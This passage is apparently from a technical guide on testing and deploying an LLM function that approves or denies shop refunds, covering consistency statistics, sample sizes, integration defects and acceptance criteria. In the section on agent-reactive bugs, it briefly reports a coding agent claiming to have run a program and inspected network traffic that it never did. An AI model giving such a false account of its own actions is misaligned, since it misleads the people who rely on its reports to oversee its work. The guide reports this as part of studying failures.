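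### Pairs in which the answer must change

A function that approves every request passes all of these tests. The developers therefore need a second set of pairs, in which the decision must change. For example, they could change "The kettle arrived with a cracked base. Please refund me" to "The kettle arrived in perfect condition, but I've changed my mind. Please refund me". The shop's policy requires "approve" for the first and "deny" for the second, so a function that always approves fails every such pair.

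The test should check for the expected decisions in each pair, not just that they differ. A function that picked decisions at random with the 60–30–10 split, regardless of the message, would change its decision on 54% of the pairs but go from "approve" to "deny" on only 18%.

The relevant and irrelevant edits should also be about the same size. If the irrelevant edits change one digit and the relevant ones rewrite the whole message, a function that reacts to any large edit could pass both sets of tests.

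Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) combined both kinds of test in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*. They wrote 108 yes-or-no questions about shapes, such as whether every green figure must be a triangle if every triangle is green. They made two more sets, one by adding facts and the other by replacing words such as "triangle" with invented ones. In a fourth set they negated the question, as in "can there be a green figure which is not a triangle?", so that the right answer changed from no to yes.

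### Subtracting ordinary variation

Suppose that for one request, the function gives answer *a* with probability p_a under the original order number and q_a under the new one. Two independent repeats of the original both give answer *a* with probability p_a², so the chance that they disagree is 1 − Σ p_a². For two repeats of the variant, it is 1 − Σ q_a². An original and a variant disagree with probability 1 − Σ p_a q_a. Subtracting the average disagreement between repeats from the disagreement between original and variant gives

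(1 − Σ p_a q_a) − ½[(1 − Σ p_a²) + (1 − Σ q_a²)] = ½ Σ (p_a − q_a)²

The result is zero when the order number has no effect on the probabilities, and positive otherwise. It holds however random the function is.

Suppose the function approves a request 95% of the time with the first order number and 80% of the time with the second, and otherwise denies it. A run with the first number and a run with the second disagree with probability 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.23. Two runs with the same number disagree with probability 0.095 for the first number and 0.32 for the second, an average of 0.2075. The difference, 0.0225, is half the sum of the squared changes in the approval and denial rates (0.15² + 0.15²). So ordinary variation accounts for nearly 21 percentage points of the 23% disagreement, and the order number accounts for about two.

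Here, a difference of two points means that the customer with the second number is four times as likely to be refused. Squaring makes a moderate shift look small, so the developers should also report the two approval rates. But when they average those rates over many requests, a number that helps some customers and hurts others can appear to have no effect. The squares avoid this problem because they can't cancel each other out.

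In code, the calculation for one request is short:

```python
from itertools import combinations, product

def share_different(pairs):
    pairs = list(pairs)
    return sum(a != b for a, b in pairs) / len(pairs)

def excess(original, variant):
    repeats = (share_different(combinations(original, 2))
               + share_different(combinations(variant, 2))) / 2
    return share_different(product(original, variant)) - repeats
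```

With only two runs each of the original and the variant, the result for a single request is very noisy and can be negative. For example, it is −0.5 if both versions got one "approve" and one "deny". The developers should keep the negative values when they average over all 300 requests, because dropping them would make the average positive even if the change had no effect.

They also need repeats of both versions. In the example, subtracting only the disagreement among the original's repeats would give 0.23 − 0.095 = 0.135, six times the correct value. If the original had been the order with 80% approval, the same mistake would give 0.23 − 0.32 = −0.09, wrongly suggesting that changing the number had made the function more consistent.

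Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn this kind of comparison into a significance test. They collect several outputs for the original prompt and the same number for the changed one. They score the similarity of every pair of original outputs and of every pair with one output from each prompt, then measure how much the two sets of scores differ. To see what chance would produce, they shuffle all the outputs into two random groups many times and recalculate the difference each time. If the real grouping gives a larger difference than nearly all the random ones, the change probably had an effect. They shuffle the outputs rather than the scores because two scores that share an output aren't independent.

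Their measure leaves out repeats of the changed prompt, so it can miss a large effect. Suppose the function approves the original half the time and the variant every time, and the similarity score records only whether two decisions match. Two decisions on the original then match half the time, and so do a decision on the original and one on the variant, so the two sets of scores look the same. The formula above gives 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, because it includes the variant's repeats, which always match. The developers can keep the shuffling and use this difference as the measure.

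### Is the order number special?

Changing an order number might affect the decision only because any change to the prompt does. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found this pattern with medical questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of 919 cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they only reworded one sentence. The model was about as sensitive to wording as to gender, so the first figure alone is not good evidence that it was sensitive to gender in particular.

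They then revisited an earlier study's claim that gender and writing style influenced models' advice to patients. They tested two Llama models on three questions about each of 100 cases, with four kinds of edit, for 24 combinations of model, question and edit. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than repeating the prompt did. In 12 of those 14, the effect disappeared when they compared the edit with a paraphrase that altered the same share of the text.

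The edits being compared had to be similar in size because larger paraphrases changed more answers. On one of the three questions, answers changed in 6% of cases when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%. Changing an order number alters only a small part of the prompt, so a fair comparison would be substituting a synonym or moving a comma.

Yang, Levy and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a known effect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked the smaller Llama model whether the patient was male, its answer changed in 87% of cases. Adding one year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answers, as it should. The shop could run both checks by changing a message's complaint from a damaged kettle to a change of mind, which should affect the answers, and by adding a space at the end of the message, which should not.

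The null results are weaker evidence than the positive ones. With 100 cases, the tests could easily miss moderate effects. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would raise the baseline and hide real effects of gender.

For the shop, comparing with repeats shows whether the order number affects the decision at all, which the specification forbids. Comparing with rewording shows whether changing the number has more effect than other small edits. If it does, the developers can take the number out of the prompt. If it doesn't, removing the number won't help much, and they would do better to clarify the policy in the prompt.

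### An audit of 30 million programs

A baseline can also change which irrelevant detail seems to matter. In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas and had them write programs for fixed tasks from two benchmarks. The personas specified a gender, one of 112 countries or one of 234 occupations, none of which should affect the code. The researchers ran 30.73 million of the resulting programs and measured whether each passed its tests and how closely its text and structure resembled a reference solution.

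The researchers tested whether a persona's country, gender or occupation affected the average resemblance score by shuffling the results among the personas within each task 1,000 times and measuring how much variation remained. Occupation was the most consistent influence, with scores varying significantly more than chance between occupations in 10 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. In the typical combination, scores varied no more between the real countries than between the shuffled ones. The raw averages varied more between countries than between genders or occupations in 12 of the 14 combinations, but each country's average came from fewer programs, and averages of fewer results vary more by chance.

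Beyond chance, resemblance scores typically varied by only 0.14 points between occupations. In the six combinations with complete data and high pass rates, occupation had no detectable effect on whether the programs passed. The occupations with the highest pass rates also differed from model to model, so the study found no group with consistently better results across models.

The shuffling does not show that the meaning of the personas caused the differences. The researchers ran each prompt only once and did not try every persona with several wordings. When they regrouped the gender results by the noun in the persona, ignoring gender, they found significant differences in 6 of the 14 combinations, compared with 7 when grouped by gender. The model may have been reacting to the choice of noun. Separating the effect of meaning from that of wording would require the design described for the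 refund function, which uses repeated runs, rewordings and changes to the field itself.

### Which rate to report

The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the decision changes. It is easy to explain, but it means little unless it is compared with the flip rate for repeats. It also misses changes in probability that don't change the decision. In another experiment, Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the gendered words in biographies and asked Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the swap than for a paraphrase. But changing the person from a man to a woman consistently moved the model's probabilities towards "nurse". An effect like this would matter more in borderline cases, and a test set may contain few of them.

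Some measures are calculated from many runs of a single input. *Pass^k* is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds 95% of the time, independently, pass^8 is 0.95^8, or about 0.66. This measure suits a caller that needs every answer in a series to be right, but calculating it requires knowing which answers are right. In *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson use a similar score for programming questions, the share that a model answers correctly in every run. They report it beside ordinary accuracy and the share that the model answers correctly at least once.

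An average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k. If the function succeeds 95% of the time on every request, average pass^8 is 66%. If it always succeeds on 95% of requests and never on the rest, the average success rate is the same but average pass^8 is 95%. Developers have to run each request several times to find out which case applies.

To measure *answer consistency at a level*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, ask a multiple-choice question ten times and count the model as consistent if at least nine answers are the same, whether or not they are right. At a temperature of 0.3, three small models were consistent on 53% to 79% of general-knowledge questions, and three larger ones on 96% to 99%. The larger Llama model was consistent on 98% of the questions, but its consistent answer was wrong on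 18% of all the questions.

The researchers treat nine matching answers out of ten as 99% consistency, which is too generous for a single question. A function that gives its usual answer only 90% of the time still has a 74% chance of giving it at least nine times in ten runs.

The table applies these measures to the two order numbers from the earlier example, where "approve" is the right decision:

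| Measure | 95% approval | 80% approval |
|---|---|---|
| Two repeats disagree | 9.5% | 32% |
| All eight attempts succeed (pass^8) | 66% | 17% |
| At least nine of ten answers match | 91% | 38% |

Developers sometimes report the result for the *worst variant* instead. This shows how badly the function can serve a single customer, but the worst result tends to drop as they test more variants, even if the differences between variants have no effect. Suppose the function approves a request 95% of the time whatever the order number. If the developers try 20 numbers once each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will not be approved. They should run the apparent worst variant again several times before concluding that it caused the failure.

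### Why average accuracy hides changes

An irrelevant change can alter many individual answers while accuracy stays about the same, as happened with the renamed chip designs. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) described these changed answers, or "flips", in models that developers had compressed to use fewer computing resources, and proposed reporting flips alongside accuracy.

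Changes in individual answers that cancel out in the overall accuracy are common. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Singh also tested two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. They scored 74.3% and 73.7%, but their results differed on 17.7% of the problems, 9.1% in one direction and 8.5% in the other.

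*McNemar's test*, the usual significance test for paired results like these, uses only the pairs that changed to check whether one direction of change is more common than the other. Suppose new order numbers changed 40 of the shop's decisions, 30 from "approve" to "deny" and 10 the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so the new numbers almost certainly make denials more likely. A 20–20 split would give no sign of an effect, even though 40 decisions changed. The test can detect a bias, but the developers still need the comparison with repeats to find changes that cancel out.

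Raganato and colleagues used McNemar's test to conclude that their models' behaviour was generally "invariant" across the four sets of questions about shapes. The test shows only that the models did about equally well on each set, not that they got the same questions right. A model that guesses would also pass, and most of the models did little better than guessing.

Nor does a non-significant result show that a change is harmless, since a small enough test will find nothing. Singh recommends stating in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, then testing whether the true difference is smaller than that. If a share *d* of the results change and the acceptable difference is *m*, the number of items needed is about

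n = (2.49 / m)² × d

This gives an 80% chance of confirming that the difference is acceptable when the true difference is zero, and at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a difference as large as *m*. If new order numbers changed 3% of decisions and the shop would tolerate a shift of one percentage point in its approval rate, it would need roughly 1,900 requests. Halving the tolerated shift would quadruple the number of requests needed.

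### How many requests are enough

Suppose the developers test 300 independent requests and find no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. They can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives this upper limit approximately, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Many teams would stop at 50, which only shows that the rate is below about 6%.

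Making ten variants of each of 30 requests also gives 300 tests, but they are not independent. If the function handles one complaint about a cracked kettle well, it will probably handle nine rewordings of it well too. In the worst case, the ten variants of each request always succeed or fail together, so the developers have only 30 independent trials. If none of those fail, the developers can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 10%. The upper limit that the 300 tests support is between 1% and 10%, depending on how alike the variants' results are, which the developers can't measure if no test fails.

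Kaplan had the same problem with 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and treated the question rather than the paraphrase as the independent unit. Repeated runs of one request should likewise be treated as one unit. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, cites evidence that accounting for repeated sampling can more than triple the margin of error.

The standard method is to resample by request. If the developers tested 300 requests, they draw 300 at random from that set, allowing the same one to come up more than once, and keep all the variants and repeats of each request together. They then recalculate the result, such as the average excess disagreement. They repeat the draw and the calculation 1,000 times or more, and the middle 95% of the results gives a range for the true value. If the test found no failures, no resample will contain any, so the developers need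 to use the calculation above instead.

Because of this clustering, extra calls are usually more useful on new requests than on more variants of the same ones. Each request needs at least two runs of the original and two of the variant, so that there are repeats to compare. More runs than that help mainly when the developers want to know about one particular request. With two runs of each, the four outputs can be split into the two groups in only six ways, too few to show that a difference is significant for that request alone.

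The developers also need to allow for the number of fields they test. If they check 20 irrelevant fields and call a result significant when chance would produce it 5% of the time, they should expect one false alarm even if no field has any effect. Yang, Levy and colleagues ran tests in groups of 12, so they divided their 5% threshold by 12. This remedy is simple and rather strict.

### Hunting for faults and estimating failures

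Zhao distinguishes *debug testing*, which looks for failures so developers can fix them, from *acceptance testing*, which estimates how often failures will happen in use. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, in which an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving test.

For debug testing, the developers should choose difficult requests: vague complaints, odd spellings, and order numbers that look like dates or prices. The worst variant is useful here because it shows where to look. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) suggests starting with five to ten relations specific to the application and running them whenever the model or the prompt changes. Some false alarms don't matter much, as long as the developers watch for a rise in the failure rate rather than treating every failure as a fault.

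Zhao notes that one set of tests can serve both purposes if the developers test the difficult cases more heavily and then weight the results by the operational profile. Suppose half of the test requests are vague, and a new order number changes the decision on 8% of the vague ones and 1% of the clear ones. In the test, 4.5% of the decisions change. If 10% of real requests are vague, the weighted rate is 1.7%.

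The developers can't use the same requests to repair the function and then to estimate its failure rate. Once they have edited the prompt until those 300 requests pass, the results on those requests no longer indicate how often the function will fail on others. They need to set some requests aside before they start editing, or draw new ones from the log.

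## What to establish before the output drives code

A shop no longer has to build its own refund software. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (December 2026) reported that Amazon's cloud company had added these agents to Amazon Connect Customer, its AI software for customer service departments. The shop still has to decide when code may act on the software's answers before a person checks them, whoever built it.

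### When only code reads the answer

If `decide_refund` returns "deny" with the reason "The parcel arrived in pieces," an employee who read both would see that the reason contradicts the decision. The shop's code checks only the decision, so it sends the refusal.

Errors also spread. If a function misreads a claim for £20.50 as £2,050 and writes that to a database, every later function treats that amount as correct. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents, describes how one failed step can cascade through later ones. By the time anyone notices, the shop may have paid the money and sent the customer an email it can't take back.

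Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied bug reports for four popular tools for running or building agents. They found 255 bugs that appeared only when the model gave a particular response and the surrounding code handled it badly. In 108 of these (42%), the agent seemed to work normally but the result was wrong, with no error or warning. Another 71 were crashes. In one of the 108, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reported that it had started a program and inspected its network traffic, but it had no access to the tools for doing so, and the log contained no such actions.

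The true share of silent errors is probably higher, because the study included only bugs that users noticed and reported. The mix of bugs also varied between tools. Crashes made up 37 of the 47 bugs in LangChain, a library for building agents, but only 2 of the 82 in Codex. One LangChain program crashed because the model replied with a greeting that the code couldn't parse, but the crash at least alerted the developers to the problem.

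### An incident with government contracts

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, an engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a script to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged. The script used an OpenAI model first to extract details such as each contract's total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without it. In both steps, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document.

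The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. For one contract, it returned "not found" for every field but still flagged the contract, on the assumption that it covered "administrative or related support services". According to ProPublica, the contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients.

A line of ordinary code could have prevented this by sending a person any contract that had no data, and `decide_refund` needs a similar check for empty messages. Better availability, determinism or reliability would not have helped, because the script got a usable response and a perfectly consistent model could have flagged the same contract every time.

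The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia and the department both say people reviewed contracts before any cancellation. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had since cancelled, but did not establish that the script was the reason. It is also unclear how thorough the reviews were. Before Lavingia arrived, employees sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters.

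### Defects in the surrounding code

*LIDL* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *integration defects* for faults caused by mismatches between prompts, model calls, settings and outputs, as well as by ordinary coding errors. These defects have been common for years. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found 546 of them in 100 open-source applications. In 26 of those applications, the model's output could arrive in a format that the next step couldn't use.

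*LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) scanned 692 open-source projects for nine poor practices and found at least one in 73.5% of them. About 55% of the projects called a model by a general name instead of a fixed version. About 44% expected structured data without enforcing a schema, and 42% left out limits such as a deadline or a maximum number of retries.

These figures count automatic warnings from a scanner that checks one file at a time, so it can't detect a setting in another file. In a hand-checked sample, 13 of its 97 warnings about model versions were wrong, but it also missed 14 real cases. These errors nearly cancel out, so the 55% may be roughly right. Commercial software may differ. The problems were usually confined to a few files, with a median of four per affected project, so developers can fix many of them by routing every model call through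 one shared function that sets the version, deadline and schema.

### Which properties each use needs

| Use | What it needs most | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Paying or refusing refunds | Correct and reliable decisions | Identical wording, and an instant answer if staff can take over |
| Replaying old decisions for an auditor | Determinism, with the old model and prompt still available | Speed |
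| Answering customers in a live chat | Availability within seconds | Identical wording |
| Sorting a year of old messages overnight | Correct and reliable labels | Availability at any particular moment |
| Drafting a reply for an employee to edit | Little of any property | Most of them, provided the employee reads the draft |

Some functions fit more than one row. A live chat that can also pay refunds needs both availability and correct, reliable decisions.

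FINOS's *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, part of an AI governance framework for the finance industry, warns that reproducing past behaviour is often impossible without deterministic decoding and tightly controlled inputs. A complete log is enough if a bank only has to show what a function returned, but a bank that has to reproduce the result may need to run its own model.

### Retries, caches and schemas

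Retries can replace missing responses but don't correct wrong ones, and they can repeat an action the function has already taken. If `decide_refund` paid refunds itself and timed out just after a payment, a retry could pay again. The usual protection is to give each refund a unique key and have the payment system ignore a second request with the same key. Developers should also limit the number of attempts, since retry loops accounted for 33 of the agent bugs that Chen and colleagues studied.

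Asking the model to repair a malformed answer doesn't always work. Shao and colleagues tested an application that turns questions into database queries, and 24% of its queries had syntax errors. Simple rules or another attempt with the error message could fix about 27% of these, leaving errors in roughly 18% of all queries. The study used older models, but even with newer ones, a query that runs can still fetch the wrong data.

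A cache repeats an answer whether it is right or wrong. Suppose 500 customers pick the same sentence, "My item arrived damaged", from a menu, and the function wrongly denies such requests 10% of the time. Without a cache, about 50 of them get a wrong denial. With a cache that stores the first answer for everyone, there is a 90% chance that no customer is wrongly denied and a 10% chance that all 500 are. The cache leaves the average number of wrong denials unchanged but makes the bad case far worse. The shop should clear the cache whenever the model, prompt or refund policy changes, or it will keep applying old decisions.

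A schema fixes the form of an answer, which prevents most of what *When Agents Fail* (2026) calls parsing bugs, where the output doesn't match the structure the code expects. But one developer surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reported many "cases where the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong". Ordinary code can catch some of these. For instance, it can check that the order exists, the shop hasn't already refunded it, and the refund is no larger than the payment, but not whether the kettle was broken.

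### Keeping identifiers out of the prompt

The developers could simply delete the order number from the prompt template, but customers also type it in their messages, and the reason may need to mention it. They can instead replace each identifier with a fixed placeholder before the call and restore it afterwards:

```python
def decide_refund(order_number, customer_number, message):
    masked = message.replace(order_number, "ORDER_A")
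    masked = masked.replace(customer_number, "CUSTOMER_A")

    result = ask_model("ORDER_A", "CUSTOMER_A", masked)

    reason = result.reason.replace("ORDER_A", order_number)
    result.reason = reason.replace("CUSTOMER_A", customer_number)
    return result
```

Two requests that differ only in their order numbers now produce identical prompts, so the order number can't influence the model. The developers can confirm this by comparing the two prompts, without calling the model. The decisions may still differ by chance, but both requests are equally likely to be approved. If the model is also deterministic, both requests always get the same decision.

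This short version would replace "7731" inside a longer number or a price, so real code should match only whole identifiers. It would also miss an order number that the customer mistyped. If a message mentions two orders, each needs its own placeholder, or the model's input won't show which kettle the customer wants to return. The model might also misspell a placeholder, so the code should check for leftover placeholders before sending the reason to the customer.

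Placeholders are suitable only for fields that don't matter. They would hide the purchase date in an order number that encodes it, for example.

Işık and Li's symbol-invariant design builds the same guarantee into the model itself. They write that developers can convert an existing model to this design with little extra training.

### Voting and declining to decide

The function can also ask the model several times and take the majority decision. Suppose that only "approve" and "deny" are possible and that the model is right 90% of the time on a certain request. The chance that at least three of five independent answers are right is

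10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.99

On a request where the model is right only 30% of the time, the same calculation gives a 16% chance that the majority answer is right. Voting favors whichever answer is more common, so it lowers accuracy on difficult requests like this one.

Suppose 90% of requests are of the first kind and 10% are of the second. A single answer is then right 84% of the time, and a vote of five is right 91% of the time. Putting the 84% average into the formula would give 97%, because the formula assumes every request is equally difficult.

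The function could instead *abstain*, passing a request to staff unless enough of the answers agree. These are the results for the same mixture of requests:

| Rule | Wrong automatic decisions | Requests passed to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Use one answer | 16% | 0% |
| Take the majority of five | 9.1% | 0% |
| Require at least four of five to agree | 5.3% | 12% |
| Require all five to agree | 1.7% | 45% |

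Each of the last three rules costs five calls per request. None of them catches a mistake that the model makes every time.

A second model may help with such mistakes, but the same requests are often difficult for both models. In the mixture above, one function is wrong on 16% of requests. If a second function had the same overall error rate and its errors were independent of the first's, both would be wrong on 0.16², or 2.6%, of requests. If the two had the same error rate on each kind of request, and their errors were independent only within each kind, both would be wrong on 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.7², or 5.8%.

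Well before language models, experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task showed that the programs could fail on the same inputs. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested pairs of programs that 14 language models wrote for three programming exercises. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same test. Pairing improved reliability, especially when the two programs came from different sources, but their failures still overlapped. The study covers generated programs, so it is only indirect evidence about models that judge refund requests.

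### What people should review

If the shop gets 1,000 requests a day and staff take three minutes to review each one they check, the four-out-of-five rule creates about six hours of work a day, and requiring all five answers to agree creates almost 23. A shop with one reviewer can't use the stricter rule, because a rushed reviewer may approve whatever the function suggests.

Staff should read the customer's message before they see the function's decision and reason, because the reason will tend to support the decision even when the decision is wrong. They should also check a random sample of the requests on which all the answers agreed.

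For decisions that nobody reviews, the shop can make mistakes easier to reverse. It could hold each payment for a day, or require an employee to approve refunds above £100.

### Having the model write ordinary code

The developers could also ask a model to write the refund rules as ordinary code, then check and test that code before using it. Like the Ethereum trading programs in Wu's study, the code keeps working when the model is unavailable. It can also be deterministic, and anyone can read it to see whether it uses the order number. It may contain mistakes, but the developers can find and fix them once instead of watching for new ones on every call.

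Ordinary code works well for exact rules, such as calculating a partial refund or applying a 30-day limit, but badly for reading messages. The earlier keyword rule, for example, missed "with a cracked base". A sensible compromise is to have the model choose one of four descriptions ("damaged", "not delivered", "changed mind" or "unclear") and have ordinary code turn that into a decision. The model can still misread the message, but it no longer has to interpret the policy, and the developers can test the code for all four descriptions in a minute.

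### Customers who try again

A low average error rate offers little protection against a customer who can resubmit a request. Suppose the function should deny a certain request but approves it 10% of the time. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one approval in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A function might wrongly approve only 1% of undeserved refund requests on average but have a 10% chance of approving a particular one, and the customer can resubmit it until it is approved. Resubmitting can work even if the function is deterministic, because the customer can change a few words each time. Customers have no reason to resubmit after an approval, so repeated attempts increase the number of refunds. If everyone whose undeserved request has a 10% chance of approval on each attempt tries up to three times, 27% of them get a refund.

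A majority vote of five lowers the chance of an approval from 10% to 0.9% per attempt, but a customer who tries 20 times still has a 16% chance of at least one approval. Caching answers by message doesn't help if the customer changes the message, even by a comma. It is better to use ordinary code, which the developers can inspect, to store the first decision under the order number and send any later request about that order to staff. An honest customer who is wrongly denied then also reaches a person on the second attempt.

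### Changes that void earlier tests

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt and surrounding software. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Those marks would have broken a program that ran the output directly, though a person could have ignored them.

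Chenail-Larcher and colleagues recommend requesting a fixed version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", instead of the general name "gpt-4o", which the provider can point to a newer model. Answers can still get worse even when the model stays the same, as they did because of bugs in Anthropic's servers in 2025 and changes to the software around Claude Code in 2026.

Providers can also remove features. O'Reilly notes that Anthropic used to let developers write the beginning of the model's answer, which helped them control its format, but stopped supporting this in new models, starting with Claude 4.6. Developers must redesign code that relied on it before moving to a newer model, and the redesigned function needs new tests.

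Any edit to the prompt also requires new tests, even if it only corrects one sentence. So does any change to *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Shao and colleagues describe an application that identified documents by their topic labels, so adding a document could overwrite an older one with the same topics. If the shop's software did this, a new page about returns could erase part of the refund policy without any change to the model or the code.

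The function also needs separate tests for failover to another provider's model and for changes in the shop's customers, for instance when the shop starts selling in another country.

### An acceptance statement for `decide_refund`

Before the shop lets the function pay refunds, it can write down what it requires, how it tested the function and where the results apply. In this invented example, staff made the real decisions for 30 days while the function processed the same requests in the background. The developers then drew 1,500 requests at random from the log, none of which they had used to improve the prompt.

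The scope might read:

> We accept `decide_refund` for English messages from our web form about orders of up to £100. This acceptance covers one fixed model version from one provider, prompt version 14 and the refund policy of 1 November 2026. Failed calls go to staff. The function makes one automatic decision per order, and staff handle any later request about that order.

The thresholds and results are:

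| Requirement | Threshold | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A usable response arrives within ten seconds | At least 99.5% over the month and 98% on every day | 30,000 requests | 99.7%, and 98.4% on the worst day |
| The function wrongly approves or denies a request | At most 1% | 1,500 requests that two employees judged independently | 6 requests (0.4%), upper limit 0.8% |
| The decision changes on a repeat | At most 1% | The same 1,500, sent twice | 8 pairs (0.5%), upper limit 0.96% |
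| The decision changes after a rewording | At most 2% | One rewording of each, which staff checked | 19 pairs (1.3%), upper limit 1.9% |
| The prompt contains a real order or customer number | Never | All 1,500 prompts | None |
| The function passes a request to staff | At most 15% | 30,000 requests | 12% |

The shop compares the upper 95% confidence limits with its thresholds. If 24 decisions had changed after a rewording, the upper limit would have been 2.2%, and the shop should have rejected the function. The availability figures have no such limit because outages cluster, so the shop sets a separate minimum for the worst day.

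The statement doesn't require determinism, because nothing in the shop's process depends on identical text. The shop still stores every prompt, response and model version so that it can investigate complaints.

The thresholds should depend on how much harm mistakes do. At 1,000 requests a day, an error rate of 0.8% means about eight wrong decisions daily. If all eight were approvals at the £100 maximum, the shop would lose £800 a day. If it can't afford that, it needs a lower error threshold or a lower maximum order value. Wrong denials drive away customers instead, so it may want a separate threshold for them.

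The statement also lists what would require a new test:

- a new model version, provider or route
- any edit to the prompt, schema, refund policy or placeholder code
- the addition of retrieval, or later changes to its documents
- a new language, web form or type of product
- six or more changed decisions in the nightly check
- three months since the last full test

Each night, the developers send the same 300 stored requests and compare the decisions with the original ones. Since about 0.5% of decisions change on a repeat, they should expect one or two differences a night. Six or more would occur by chance about twice a year. If something altered another 3% of decisions, the first night's check would show six or more differences about 95% of the time.
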